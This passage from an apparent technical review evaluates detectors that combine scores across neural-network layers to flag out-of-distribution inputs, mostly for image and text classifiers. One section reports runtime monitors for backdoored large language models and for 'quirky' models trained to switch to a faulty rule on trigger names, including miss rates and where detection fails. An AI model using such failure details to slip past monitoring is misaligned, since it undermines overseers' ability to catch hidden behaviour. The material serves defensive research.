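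The benchmark covers English, French, German and Spanish, with tasks such as classifying sentiment, news topics, customers' banking questions and court judgments. Each network, a version of BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa, is trained on one dataset and then given texts from another in the same language. The paper's introduction reports four models and over 186 dataset pairs, but later the paper reports six models and 180 pairs. It also describes tasks with up to 150 classes, though the training datasets in its list of pairs have at most 77 classes.

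The table gives the average AUROC for each combination of layer score and aggregation rule.

| Aggregation rule | Mahalanobis layer scores | Cosine layer scores | Depth layer scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92% | 92% | 66% |
| Mean of all layers | 74% | 93% | 84% |
| Isolation forest | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Local outlier factor | 87% | 93% | 82% |
| Mahalanobis | 90% | 93% | 81% |
| Cosine | 88% | 98% | 89% |
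| Depth | 81% | 99% | 82% |
| Best single layer, chosen by an oracle | 95% | 97% | 90% |

The isolation forest is the most dependable choice. It does better than the last layer with all three scores, though by only two points with the Mahalanobis and cosine scores. With the Mahalanobis and depth scores, it comes within a point of the oracle. The other anomaly detectors all do worse than the last layer when the layer scores are Mahalanobis distances.

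Only two combinations beat the oracle, both with cosine layer scores. They can do so because the oracle uses one layer at a time. But Darrin and colleagues picked the best of fifteen combinations on the same benchmark they used to compare them, so the 99% is probably a little too high. Some results also look too good. On the French datasets, cosine scores combined by the cosine rule reached an average AUROC of 100%, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. I would want to see someone reproduce that before relying on it.

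The comparison with the mean doesn't show how much of the gain comes from treating the list of scores as a data point. The plain mean of Mahalanobis scores does very badly, perhaps because a few layers with large scores dominate it. An isolation forest isn't affected by differences in scale, since it splits each layer's scores within their own range. Part of its 20-point advantage could therefore come from removing the effect of scale. A sum of standardised scores would also do this, but the paper doesn't test one.

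Fitting a separate detector for each class matters a lot. When Darrin and colleagues joined the scores for all layers and classes into one long list, the isolation forest's average AUROC fell from 92% to 83%, and the local outlier factor's fell to chance. With 12 layers and 77 classes, such a list has 924 entries, most of them for classes the input doesn't belong to.

Combining the layer scores takes little extra computation. An isolation forest adds about 1.1 milliseconds per text, and the Mahalanobis rule adds about 5.8. Memory use is a bigger drawback, because a Mahalanobis detector has to store covariance matrices for every layer instead of just one.

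Darrin and colleagues also tried vision transformers trained on CIFAR images. The last layer alone already performed very well, and combining layers did not improve on it.

### The path through the layers

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the list as a path through the network and compare it with the typical path of the training data. Their layer score is high for typical inputs, the reverse of the convention used here. At each layer, it measures how far the input's features extend in the direction of each class mean, and averages the results using the classifier's own class probabilities $\sigma_c(x)$:

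$$d_\ell(x)=\sum_c \sigma_c(x)\,\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert\cos\angle\big(f_\ell(x),\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

They divide each score by $M_\ell$, the highest score at that layer in the training set. Averaging the rescaled scores over the training set gives the typical path $\bar u$. The final score is the inner product of the new path and the typical one, and a low value signals an outlier:

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell \frac{d_\ell(x)}{M_\ell}\,\bar u_\ell$$

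This is a weighted sum with layer weights $\bar u_\ell/M_\ell$, and Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that it is equivalent to a linear model. It ignores the order of the layers and can't detect a broken pattern like the one in the two-layer example. If the typical path is 0.5, 0.5, an input with the path 0.7, 0.3 gets the same final score as one that follows the typical path. The method is better understood as a way to choose layer weights without outliers than as a comparison of shapes.

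On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the path method averaged a detection rate of 74.5% and an AUROC of 94.5% across four outlier sets. The best competitor, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before scoring, averaged 67.8% and 93.0%. The path method's lead in detection rate comes entirely from the Textures images, where it detected 83.2% of outliers and ReAct detected 48.7%. On the other three sets, ReAct averaged 74.2% and the path method 71.6%. On a vision transformer, the path method detected 44.7% of outliers, compared with 52.1% for the Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer. Using Mahalanobis distances as the layer scores raised the path method's detection rate to 56.1%.

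Dadalto and colleagues also ran ordinary anomaly detectors on the same lists of scores, taken from a DenseNet trained on ImageNet. The outliers were plants from new classes (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures. The table gives detection rates at 95%.

| Aggregation rule | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 78.9% | 61.9% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
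| One-class support vector machine | 64.2% | 54.0% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Isolation forest | 60.3% | 46.9% | 36.3% | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.1% | 26.6% | 20.8% | 73.5% | 40.3% |
| Path method | 65.7% | 68.0% | 52.4% | 88.3% | 68.6% |

All three list detectors do worse on average than the penultimate layer alone, although they do better on Textures. This is the strongest evidence that the gains on text may not carry over to images.

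Dadalto and colleagues suggest that these detectors fail because the scores depend on one another in sequence. I don't find this convincing, because the Mahalanobis distance, which models dependence between layers, does worst, and the path method, which doesn't, does best. A more likely explanation is that the list detectors treat unusually high and low scores alike, although only low scores suggest an outlier here. They also compare each input with the training data as a whole, not class by class as Darrin and colleagues do.

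A more recent vision paper, *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), reports that information about the path improves outlier detection, but that the benefit depends on the architecture and the kind of shift.

### How many normal examples the second detector needs

A covariance matrix for 12 layer scores has 78 distinct entries, and one for 48 layers has 1,176. If each class has its own detector, it needs enough examples of that class to estimate every entry. With 48 layers and 30 examples of a class, the matrix has no inverse, so the detector can't compute the distance.

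Even with enough examples to compute it, the distance is smaller on average for the lists used to fit the detector than for new normal lists. With 48 Gaussian layer scores and 200 examples, the average squared distance is 47.8 for the fitted lists and 64 for new normal ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the fitted lists would therefore flag about half of new normal inputs.

The layer scores can have the same problem. The cosine score compares a text with its closest training example. For a training text, that example is the text itself, so the score is perfect at every layer unless the detector excludes the text from the comparison. Darrin and colleagues use the training data as their reference set. As with standardising, a separate calibration set would be safer, but it would leave fewer examples per class.

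### Results for large language models

Min, Pham and Sun fit a second detector with only 200 normal prompts (*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026). They tested it on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 48 layers. Before the model writes anything, the detector computes the vector of changes in the activations at the end of the prompt from each layer to the next. It standardises every entry of this vector and uses the length of the result as the layer score.

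The detector standardises the layer scores too, then computes the Mahalanobis distance of the whole list. Min and colleagues use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage so that 200 examples are enough to estimate the covariance. This method pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix with no correlations. They set the threshold by leaving out each example in turn, refitting the covariance and scoring the omitted example.

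The main test uses backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model and switched on by a trigger in the prompt. Each model has 14 combinations of attack and target behaviour. The table compares the full list of layer scores with the score from a single layer near the end of the network.

| Model | Attacks missed, one layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
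|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using the full list helps a lot on one model and makes little difference on the others. The paper's headline figures for Llama and the larger Qwen model are lower, at 4.2% and 1.3%, because they exclude one combination on each model where the detector missed about 77% of attacks. Min and colleagues argue that those two models misbehave even without the trigger, so there is little difference to detect.

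The averages for Llama also hide large differences on individual attacks. For one attack, the full list missed 5.5% of triggered prompts and the single layer missed 41.5%. For another, the full list missed 30% and the single layer 0.5%, which looks like the dilution in the twelve-layer example.

All four models exceeded the target of 10% false alarms. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation from the small calibration set, but random variation should have put some models below the target. Part of the cause may be that their leave-one-out step refits only the covariance of the list. The means and standard deviations used in each layer score still come from all 200 examples, including the one left out. For Gaussian features, this makes a new prompt's squared layer score about 2% higher on average than a calibration prompt's. With 4,096 independent features, that difference would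 be almost a full standard deviation at every layer.

A harmless prompt can also have an unusual list because it comes from a different domain. Min and colleagues found that a calibration set of general instructions didn't work for email or programming questions. After calibrating on the same domain as the prompts, they detected every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model was asked to process) whose payload was ordinary text, with 13 to 19% false alarms. An operator whose users start asking about new subjects would probably have to recalibrate.

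Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) had less consistent results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They then fitted detectors to easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard questions of both kinds.

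No detector worked for every model and task. On Mistral, aggregating local outlier factor scores across layers gave an AUROC of 99.9% for addition, compared with an average of 85.5% for the separate layers. For questions about which hemisphere a city is in, aggregation raised the AUROC from 73.2% to 84.6%. But on Llama, the average AUROC across detectors was close to chance for city populations (49%) and sentiment (53%), although the model had learned the faulty behaviour on both tasks.

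### Combining different scores instead of layers

The entries in the list don't have to come from different layers. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, started with 28 existing detection scores, including nearest-neighbour distance, Gram scores and several measures of the classifier's confidence. They combined up to four at a time by four methods:

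- In a majority vote, each score has its own threshold, and the detector flags the input if at least half the scores exceed theirs.
- The empirical distribution method counts the share of calibration inputs that score no higher than the new input on *every* score at once. A large share means the input is unusual.
- The copula method estimates the same share with a formula that models each score's distribution and the dependence between them.
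- Centre-outward quantiles match the calibration lists to points on nested spheres, so that the typical lists lie near the centre and the rare ones near the edge.

Novello and colleagues require that raising any one score never makes an input look more normal. This avoids flagging inputs for having unusually low scores, but the detector can no longer find inputs whose scores break the usual pattern between layers. In the two-layer example, about 11.5% of normal inputs score no higher than 1.2 on the first layer and no higher than −1.2 on the second, so the empirical distribution method would rate the input as quite ordinary.

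Another weakness of that method is that one very high score isn't enough to trigger a flag, because the share can't be larger than the share for any single score. With two independent scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, each score must be above roughly its 70th percentile for a flag.

They tested the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, each with outliers that resembled the training data and outliers that didn't. The largest gain was for ImageNet on outliers that resembled the training data, where the best single score had an AUROC of 83.8% and the best combinations had 88.3%. On the same kind of outliers for CIFAR-10, the best combination gained only 0.4 points.

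The choice of scores seems to matter more than the formula that combines them. Novello and colleagues selected scores by how much each contributed to good combinations. With those scores, a simple majority vote beat the best single score by 1.8 points on average over the six tests, and the copula method beat it by 2.2. They fitted the combination methods only to in-distribution inputs, but they chose which scores to combine using half of each outlier set and tested on the other half. When they instead chose scores using separate outlier datasets, many of the combinations still offered a better balance between the two kinds of outlier than any single score.

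Combining different scores doesn't always improve detection, though. Johnston and colleagues combined detectors based on activations with detectors based on how much each part of the model affected its answer. The two kinds succeeded on somewhat different tasks, but a simple combination performed no better.

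## Which layers should be included, and does adding more help?

Including every layer of the network is the easiest choice, but if the scores are summed with equal weights, each layer that doesn't detect an anomaly further dilutes the signal from the few that do.

Suppose a detector adds up $L$ independent standardised scores with equal weights, and an outlier raises $k$ of them by $d$ standard deviations each. The sum rises by $kd$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt L$, so the outlier shifts it by $kd/\sqrt L$ standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi\big(kd/\sqrt{2L}\big)$. In the table, the outlier raises the scores of two layers by two standard deviations each and doesn't affect any others. The last column is for a detector that takes the maximum score instead of the sum.

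| Layers included | Shift of the sum | AUROC, sum | Detection rate, sum | Detection rate, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 97.7% | 88% | 77% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 92.1% | 64% | 66% |
| 6 | 1.63 | 87.6% | 50% | 59% |
| 12 | 1.15 | 79.3% | 31% | 48% |

The outliers are the same in every row, so the sum gets worse only because of the unresponsive layers. Giving those layers zero weight would keep the AUROC at 97.7%.

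A new layer can improve the sum even if it responds less than the others, as long as its shift is more than about half the average shift of the layers already included. With two layers that each shift by 2, a third improves the sum if it shifts by at least 0.9.

Correlation between layers makes dilution worse. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the AUROC of the summed score is 95% with two layers and 63% with twelve.

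The maximum also loses sensitivity as layers are added, because its threshold has to rise, but it loses less than the sum does. Running separate detectors on different branches of a network is another way to avoid dilution.

### Taking the most unusual layer

*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) fits a one-class support vector machine at each layer and uses the highest score. The machines' settings are chosen with artificial outliers made by shifting training examples, so no real outliers are needed. The method also continues training the network together with the machines, so using it changes the network.

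Their tests on VGG-16, an image network with thirteen convolutional layers, compared the maximum with each layer on its own. The outliers were a mixture of LSUN scenes, TinyImageNet objects, SVHN house numbers, textures and plain-coloured images.

| Training set | Last layer, AUROC | Best single layer, AUROC | Maximum, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 91.6% (layer 13) | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.5% | 83.7% (layer 3) | 85.3% |

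The maximum of the layers' scores beats the best single layer by about two points on both training sets, and the designer doesn't have to know which layer is best. This holds on CIFAR-100 even though the twelfth layer has an AUROC of 38%, which is worse than chance. However, Wang and colleagues don't compare the maximum with a sum or an average of the same scores.

The gains depend heavily on the kind of outlier. The next table shows the AUROC for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

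| Detector | LSUN | TinyImageNet | SVHN | Textures | Plain colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, network output only | 94.0% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 85.4% | 96.8% |
| Maximum over layers | 84.4% | 88.8% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The maximum is much better on images with unusual surface patterns and clearly worse on photographs of rooms and objects. Wang and colleagues had found that ordinary linear interpolation left artefacts that made the outliers easy to detect, so they resized the photographs more carefully. This supports the earlier suspicion that early layers detected bad resizing in the LSUN and TinyImageNet sets.

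The scores that go into the maximum also aren't on a common scale. Wang and colleagues standardise each layer's features but not its scores, which have the form

$$s_\ell(x)=\rho_\ell-\sum_i\alpha_{\ell,i}\,e^{-\gamma_\ell\lVert f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

where the $x_i$ are training examples and the weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ are positive and add up to 1. For an input far from every training example, the sum is close to zero, so the score can't exceed $\rho_\ell$ however strange the input is. This limit differs between layers, and a layer with a low limit will rarely decide the result. Standardising the scores on a calibration set would reduce the problem.

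### Choosing one layer for each image

A detector can avoid dilution entirely by using a single layer but choosing it separately for each image. Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021), in *MOOD*, do this with MSDNet, whose classifiers at five depths are called exits. They compress the image without loss, as a PNG file does, and count the bits. If $b(x)$ is the number of bits and $b_{\max}$ the largest number for any in-distribution image, the detector uses exit

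$$\min\big(\lceil 5\,b(x)/b_{\max}\rceil,\;5\big)$$

A simple image, such as a handwritten digit, goes to an early exit, while a complex one, such as a photo of a cluttered room, goes to a late exit. The layer score is the image's energy score minus the average energy score of in-distribution images at the same exit, so that one threshold can be used for all five exits.

The results below are for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and are averaged over ten outlier sets. The last column gives computation relative to the full network.

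| Exit used | AUROC | Detection rate at 95% | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fourth | 85.3% | 42.9% | 84% |
| Always the last | 84.5% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Chosen by image complexity | 85.1% | 42.9% | 76% |
| Chosen at random | 83.0% | 39.2% | 65% |
| Greedy | 84.0% | 33.7% | 66% |

Choosing by complexity does about as well as always using the fourth exit, and takes 10% less computation. This is still useful because a designer without outliers wouldn't know that the fourth exit was best. But its AUROC is only about half a point higher than the last exit's, and even a random choice comes within 1.5 points of it, so the method mainly saves computation.

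The greedy rule checks the exits in order and flags the image at the first exit where its score crosses that exit's threshold. Lin and colleagues set each threshold to accept 95% of normal images. With those thresholds, the greedy rule would flag every outlier that the fourth exit flags, so it would detect at least 42.9% of outliers. The published 33.7% presumably comes from a stricter threshold, chosen to offset the extra false alarms from running five tests.

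### Averaging a few selected layers

*Mysteries of the Deep* has the most detailed evidence on how many layers to include. It covers seven kinds of vision model, including ordinary supervised transformers and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. It uses ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset.

For CLIP, the layer score is based on how similar an image is to a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". A softmax turns these similarities into probabilities, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. To get a confidence from an earlier layer, the researchers pass its features through the projection that CLIP normally applies to the last layer. For supervised models, they pass the features through the model's own classification layer instead. The detector then averages the confidences over a chosen set of layers, which always includes the last, and flags inputs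 with a low average.

Most of the improvement came from combining three to six layers. CLIP models generally improved most, the self-supervised models MAE and MoCo v3 improved moderately, and supervised transformers hardly changed. Combining many layers made detection worse for the larger CLIP model and the Perception Encoder, another model trained on images and text.

The researchers explain this by comparing the layers' features and predictions. CLIP's layers contain quite different features but often have the same top prediction, so combining them can add information without introducing conflicting predictions. Early layers of supervised models give nearly equal probabilities to all classes. This may also explain why including them does so little harm, since a score that barely varies has little effect on an unstandardised average.

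The range of three to six layers is less certain than it looks, because the study highlights the best set of each size. A 12-layer network has 11 pairs of layers that include the last one, 462 such sets of six, and one set of twelve. The best of 462 sets will tend to look better than the best of 11 even if the sets are equally good on average. The best number of layers also depends on the network and the layer score. For example, Max-Simes-Fisher did far better with all the layers of a convolutional network than with one late layer.

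To choose a set without outliers, the researchers compute the average confidence of each unlabelled in-distribution image and put these values into a histogram. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

The chosen set of layers is the one with the lowest entropy. Each candidate set contains the last layer and at most four others, so a 12-layer network has 562 candidates, including the last layer alone. The table shows the share of outliers missed when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted (FPR95).

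| CLIP model | Layers | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Last | 30.67% | 37.41% | 43.67% | 57.34% | 42.27% |
| ViT-B/16 | Selected | 15.98% | 45.58% | 35.71% | 25.51% | 30.70% |
| ViT-B/32 | Last | 33.85% | 40.99% | 46.71% | 60.90% | 45.61% |
| ViT-B/32 | Selected | 12.02% | 28.98% | 35.69% | 39.36% | 29.01% |
| ViT-L/14 | Last | 24.91% | 29.58% | 35.51% | 58.65% | 37.16% |
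| ViT-L/14 | Selected | 25.15% | 29.21% | 35.02% | 58.99% | 37.09% |

The average improvement on the two smaller models is large, but on ViT-B/16 the selected layers miss 8 percentage points more of the SUN outliers and 8 points fewer of the Places outliers. Both datasets contain photographs of scenes, so the difference is hard to explain. On ViT-L/14, the selection has almost no effect. With Pascal VOC, a smaller set of object photographs, as the in-distribution dataset, the share of outliers missed fell from 40.2% to 27.0% on ViT-B/16 but only from 44.8% to 43.8% on ViT-B/32.

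Extra layers also helped less when the last-layer detector was already good. NegLabel and CSP, which also compare images with labels outside the class list, are stronger zero-shot detectors than the simple confidence score. Adding selected layers lowered their average FPR95 by 1.6 and 2.0 points on ViT-B/16, compared with 11.6 points for the simple score.

### Does low entropy imply good separation?

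The entropy measures only how concentrated the in-distribution scores are. Detection also depends on how far the outliers' scores lie from them, which the entropy doesn't measure because it is calculated without outliers. For example, a layer that gave every input the same score would have zero entropy but detect no outliers.

For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ and bins of fixed width $w$, the entropy is approximately $\ln(\sigma/w)+1.42$, so the set of layers with the smallest standard deviation has the lowest entropy. Suppose one set's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and outliers score 0.1 lower on average, while another's have a standard deviation of 0.2 and outliers score 0.6 lower. If outliers' scores vary as much as those of normal inputs, the AUROC is 76% for the first set and 98% for the second, but the entropy rule selects the first.

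The dilution example is an even clearer counterexample. Averaging $L$ independent standardised scores shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt L$, whether or not the layers respond to outliers. Going from two layers to twelve lowers the entropy by about 0.9, which counts as an improvement under the rule, but the AUROC falls from 97.7% to 79.3%. If the bins instead stretch from the lowest score to the highest, the entropy depends only on the shape of the distribution, which is almost the same in both cases.

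Low entropy doesn't guarantee good separation. It can still be a useful guide if outliers lie about equally far from normal inputs under all the candidate layer sets, which may be roughly true of CLIP. On ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, sets with lower entropy missed fewer outliers on average. The relationship was stronger for smaller sets, so the limit of five layers probably matters a lot.

Selecting layers by entropy gave better results than selecting them by statistics such as kurtosis or the standard deviation, or averaging all the layers. Random selection performed similarly on average, but its results varied much more. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging a few layers, with entropy mainly helping to avoid a bad set.

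The researchers also conclude that no fixed set of layers works across in-distribution datasets. Only four sets were among the fifty best for both ImageNet and Pascal VOC. But those four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when layers were chosen by entropy separately for each dataset. A fixed set can therefore perform almost as well, although finding these four required outliers.

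In its theoretical argument for averaging, the paper wrongly states that averaging makes the gap in mean confidence between normal inputs and outliers larger than at any single layer. The gap after averaging is the average of the layers' gaps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Averaging can improve detection only by reducing the variation around the means.

### Using the last three stages

*Prototype Fusion* always uses the last three stages of a convolutional network, which avoids a search for layers. It computes the cosine similarity between the input and the nearest class mean at each stage, then averages the three similarities.

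The designer has to choose the layer weights and how many in-distribution examples to use for the class means. The researchers tried four weightings: equal weights, or most weight on the first, middle or last of the three stages. Equal weights worked best on all three training sets. For the class means, 5 to 10% of the training data was enough for good results, with smaller gains up to about 25%. The researchers judged both settings by how well the detector found outliers, so the method involves some tuning on outliers. The effect is probably small, since most designers would try equal weights first.

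The three stages together also did better than the penultimate layer alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This comparison isolates the effect of the layers because the score is the same. The paper doesn't test adding earlier stages, so it shows that some late layers help but not where the benefit stops.

The benefit again depends on which outliers are tested. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *Prototype Fusion* missed 43.0% of outliers on average, compared with 50.9% for a Mahalanobis detector. The advantage comes entirely from the Textures dataset, where *Prototype Fusion* missed 19.6% and the Mahalanobis detector missed 53.1%. On the other three datasets together, the Mahalanobis detector was slightly better. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, *Prototype Fusion* had an AUROC of 96.3% for SVHN but only 67.6% for CIFAR-10, where the highest class probability alone reached 75.7%.

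### A stronger detector at the penultimate layer

These gains would mean less if a better score at one layer could achieve the same. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, improve the penultimate-layer Mahalanobis score by dividing each feature vector by its length:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

They estimate the class means and covariance from these rescaled vectors, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

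Feature vectors vary in length far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. A vector of 1,024 independent standard Gaussian features has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. In SwinV2, a modern vision transformer, the lengths vary widely both between and within classes. Inputs with longer vectors get higher Mahalanobis scores whether or not they are outliers, so the detector can easily miss an outlier with a short vector.

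Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five outlier sets. Rescaling the features lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved 41 of the models. *Mahalanobis++* was the best of 16 detectors on 30 models. On a SwinV2 model, the share of missed outliers fell from 41.6% to 26.7%, a larger improvement than CLIP ViT-B/16 got from extra layers. The main exceptions were transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation, whose feature lengths already varied about as much as expected.

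The rescaling also fixes some failures that might seem to require early layers. Plain images often produce short feature vectors, which the ordinary Mahalanobis score wrongly rates as normal. With SwinV2, the ordinary score missed more than 10% of the images in ten of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, while *Mahalanobis++* did so in none. Wang and colleagues found early layers especially good at detecting plain-coloured images, but with rescaling, a designer may be able to catch many of them at the penultimate layer.

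### Is there a comparison on equal terms?

None of the four multi-layer studies above compares its detector with *Mahalanobis++*. Two of them came out before it, *Mysteries of the Deep* compares its method with other zero-shot detectors, and *Prototype Fusion* includes only the ordinary Mahalanobis score. *Mysteries of the Deep* and Müller and Hein do share some outlier datasets, on which the shares missed were:

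| Model and detector | NINCO | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, last layer | 79.7% | 90.5% | 30.7% | 57.3% |
| Zero-shot CLIP, selected layers | 66.7% | 82.8% | 16.0% | 25.5% |
| SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 81.4% | 3.5% | 41.5% |
| SwinV2-B, *Mahalanobis++* | 31.3% | 62.0% | 1.6% | 28.7% |

*Mahalanobis++* with SwinV2 does much better than CLIP with selected layers on NINCO and SSB-Hard, which contain new classes that resemble ImageNet's. However, SwinV2 was trained on ImageNet's classes and CLIP was not, so the difference may come mostly from the models. CLIP does better only on Textures.

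Two newer detectors come closer to a fair test because they also rescale each layer's features to length one. One of them, PRISM, joins the features from shallow to deep layers and finds the main directions in which normal inputs vary. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions multiplied by the squared length of the part of the features outside them. Krumpl and colleagues report that PRISM has the best average AUROC across natural, medical and industrial images, with the same settings throughout. But PRISM changes the score as well as the layers, so if it beat *Mahalanobis++*, the extra layers might not be the reason.

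MM++, from Hossain and colleagues, better isolates the effect of adding layers. It concatenates the penultimate layer's features with those of $K-1$ earlier layers and computes one Mahalanobis distance for the whole vector. With $K=1$ it is the same as *Mahalanobis++*, except that it shrinks the covariance matrix, so comparing $K=1$ with larger values would directly measure that effect.

MM++ chooses the earlier layers using a different kind of entropy, $H_\ell$, which measures how evenly a layer's variation is spread over its $D_\ell$ directions. It picks the layers where the ratio $H_\ell/D_\ell$ drops most from the previous layer. Hossain and colleagues interpret a drop as the network compressing information, but the ratio can also drop without any compression if the layer is wider than the previous one. When the variation is perfectly even, the ratio equals $\ln D_\ell/D_\ell$, which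 falls from 0.048 to 0.027 when the width doubles from 96 to 192. The rule makes more sense for transformers whose layers all have the same width.

Hossain and colleagues report that MM++ consistently beats other detectors on a version of ImageNet with few examples of some classes. The outliers they highlight, ImageNet-V2, -C, -ES and -R, are all covariate shifts, so the result provides little evidence on whether extra layers improve on *Mahalanobis++* for new classes.

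## Do weights fitted to one kind of outlier work on another?

Weights fitted to one kind of outlier work on another if both kinds raise the same layers' scores, but they can fail completely if the two kinds affect different layers. Suppose a network has two layers whose scores for normal inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Outlier A raises only the first layer's score, by 3, and outlier B raises only the second layer's score by the same amount. The best weights for detecting A give the second layer zero weight, so B doesn't change the combined score.

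| Aggregation rule | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 0 (fitted to A) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Weights 1, 0.2 | 98.1% | 66.1% |
| Weights 1, 1 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Maximum of the two scores | 97.1% | 97.1% |

Equal weights lose 5 points on A and gain 43 on B. A weight of only 0.2 on the second layer gains 16 points on B and loses almost none on A. For small weights, the gain on B grows in proportion to the weight, while the loss on A grows only with the square of the weight.

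A formula gives the general case. Let $\mathbf d_A$ and $\mathbf d_B$ be the average amounts by which the two kinds of outlier raise each layer's score, and let $S$ be the covariance of the layer scores. If the scores are Gaussian with the same covariance for all inputs, the best weights for A give an AUROC on B of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf d_A^\top S^{-1}\mathbf d_B}{\sqrt{2\,\mathbf d_A^\top S^{-1}\mathbf d_A}}\right)$$

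Doubling $\mathbf d_A$ doesn't change this value, so weights tuned on obvious outliers are also the best for subtle ones, as long as the pattern across layers is the same. A similar pattern is often good enough. If a new outlier raises the first score by 2.6 and the second by 1.5, the weights fitted to A give an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 98.3% for the best weights.

The AUROC can also fall below 50%. In the earlier example with two correlated layers, the best weights were 1.1 and −0.8. If a new kind of outlier raises only the second score by one unit, those weights give an AUROC of 14%, so the detector usually ranks these outliers as more normal than normal inputs. A plain sum would give 64%.

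### Artificial marks, pacemakers and female patients in chest X-rays

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas tested how much the pattern varies in practice. They trained a ResNet on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset to distinguish enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs. They held back 10% of the scans as normal test inputs and made outliers by adding an artificial mark to the same scans at a random position. The test is well controlled because the mark is the only difference between the two groups.

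Anthony and Kamnitsas computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. Grey squares covering 5 to 10% of the image were easiest to detect in earlier layers and hard to detect at the penultimate layer. For white rings, the AUROC peaked at a different depth. They then optimised the layer weights for each kind of mark and found that the best weights for one worsened detection of the other. Since nobody can predict which outliers a hospital will encounter, they suggest that searching for a single best weighting may be a mistake.

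They also tested two real kinds of outlier. They labelled half of the collection's frontal scans by hand to find pacemakers and other devices, then trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in scans without devices. In one test, the outliers were scans with pacemakers. In the other, they trained the networks only on men's scans and used women's scans as the outliers. The table gives the AUROC.

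| Mahalanobis detector | ResNet, pacemakers | ResNet, women's scans | VGG-16, pacemakers | VGG-16, women's scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Sum over layers, all weights 1 | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Same sum without the penultimate layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Best single point, chosen using the outliers | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

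Removing the penultimate layer from the sum raised the AUROC by 6 to 7 points on the ResNet. That layer detects these outliers poorly, and it may also have too much influence on a sum of unscaled scores.

The best point in the ResNet for detecting pacemakers was after the 51st operation, while for women's scans it was after the 44th. This led Anthony and Kamnitsas to propose separate detectors at different depths. They cut the network wherever it reduces the size of its feature maps, which gives four branches. Within each branch, they standardise the layer scores and add them up. The combined detector flags a scan if any branch's total exceeds that branch's threshold, which is similar to taking the maximum in the two-layer example.

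They used balanced accuracy to compare this with a single weighted sum. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of outliers flagged and the share of normal scans accepted, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Detector (ResNet) | Pacemakers | Women's scans | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sum, equal weights | 70.37% | 64.63% | 67.64% |
| One sum, optimised weights | 70.90% | 64.89% | 68.14% |
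| Four branches | 75.16% | 67.26% | 71.40% |

The separate branches score about three points higher than the optimised weights, but this gain may not come only from using separate detectors. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the four thresholds by a grid search on the same two outlier tasks, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what such a system could achieve. The branch detector also used only scores taken after ReLU operations (which set negative activations to zero), and these tended to work better in their other tests. A designer without outlier examples could set each threshold to accept 98.75% of normal scans, which would keep the total false alarm rate at or below 5%, but the paper doesn't test this.

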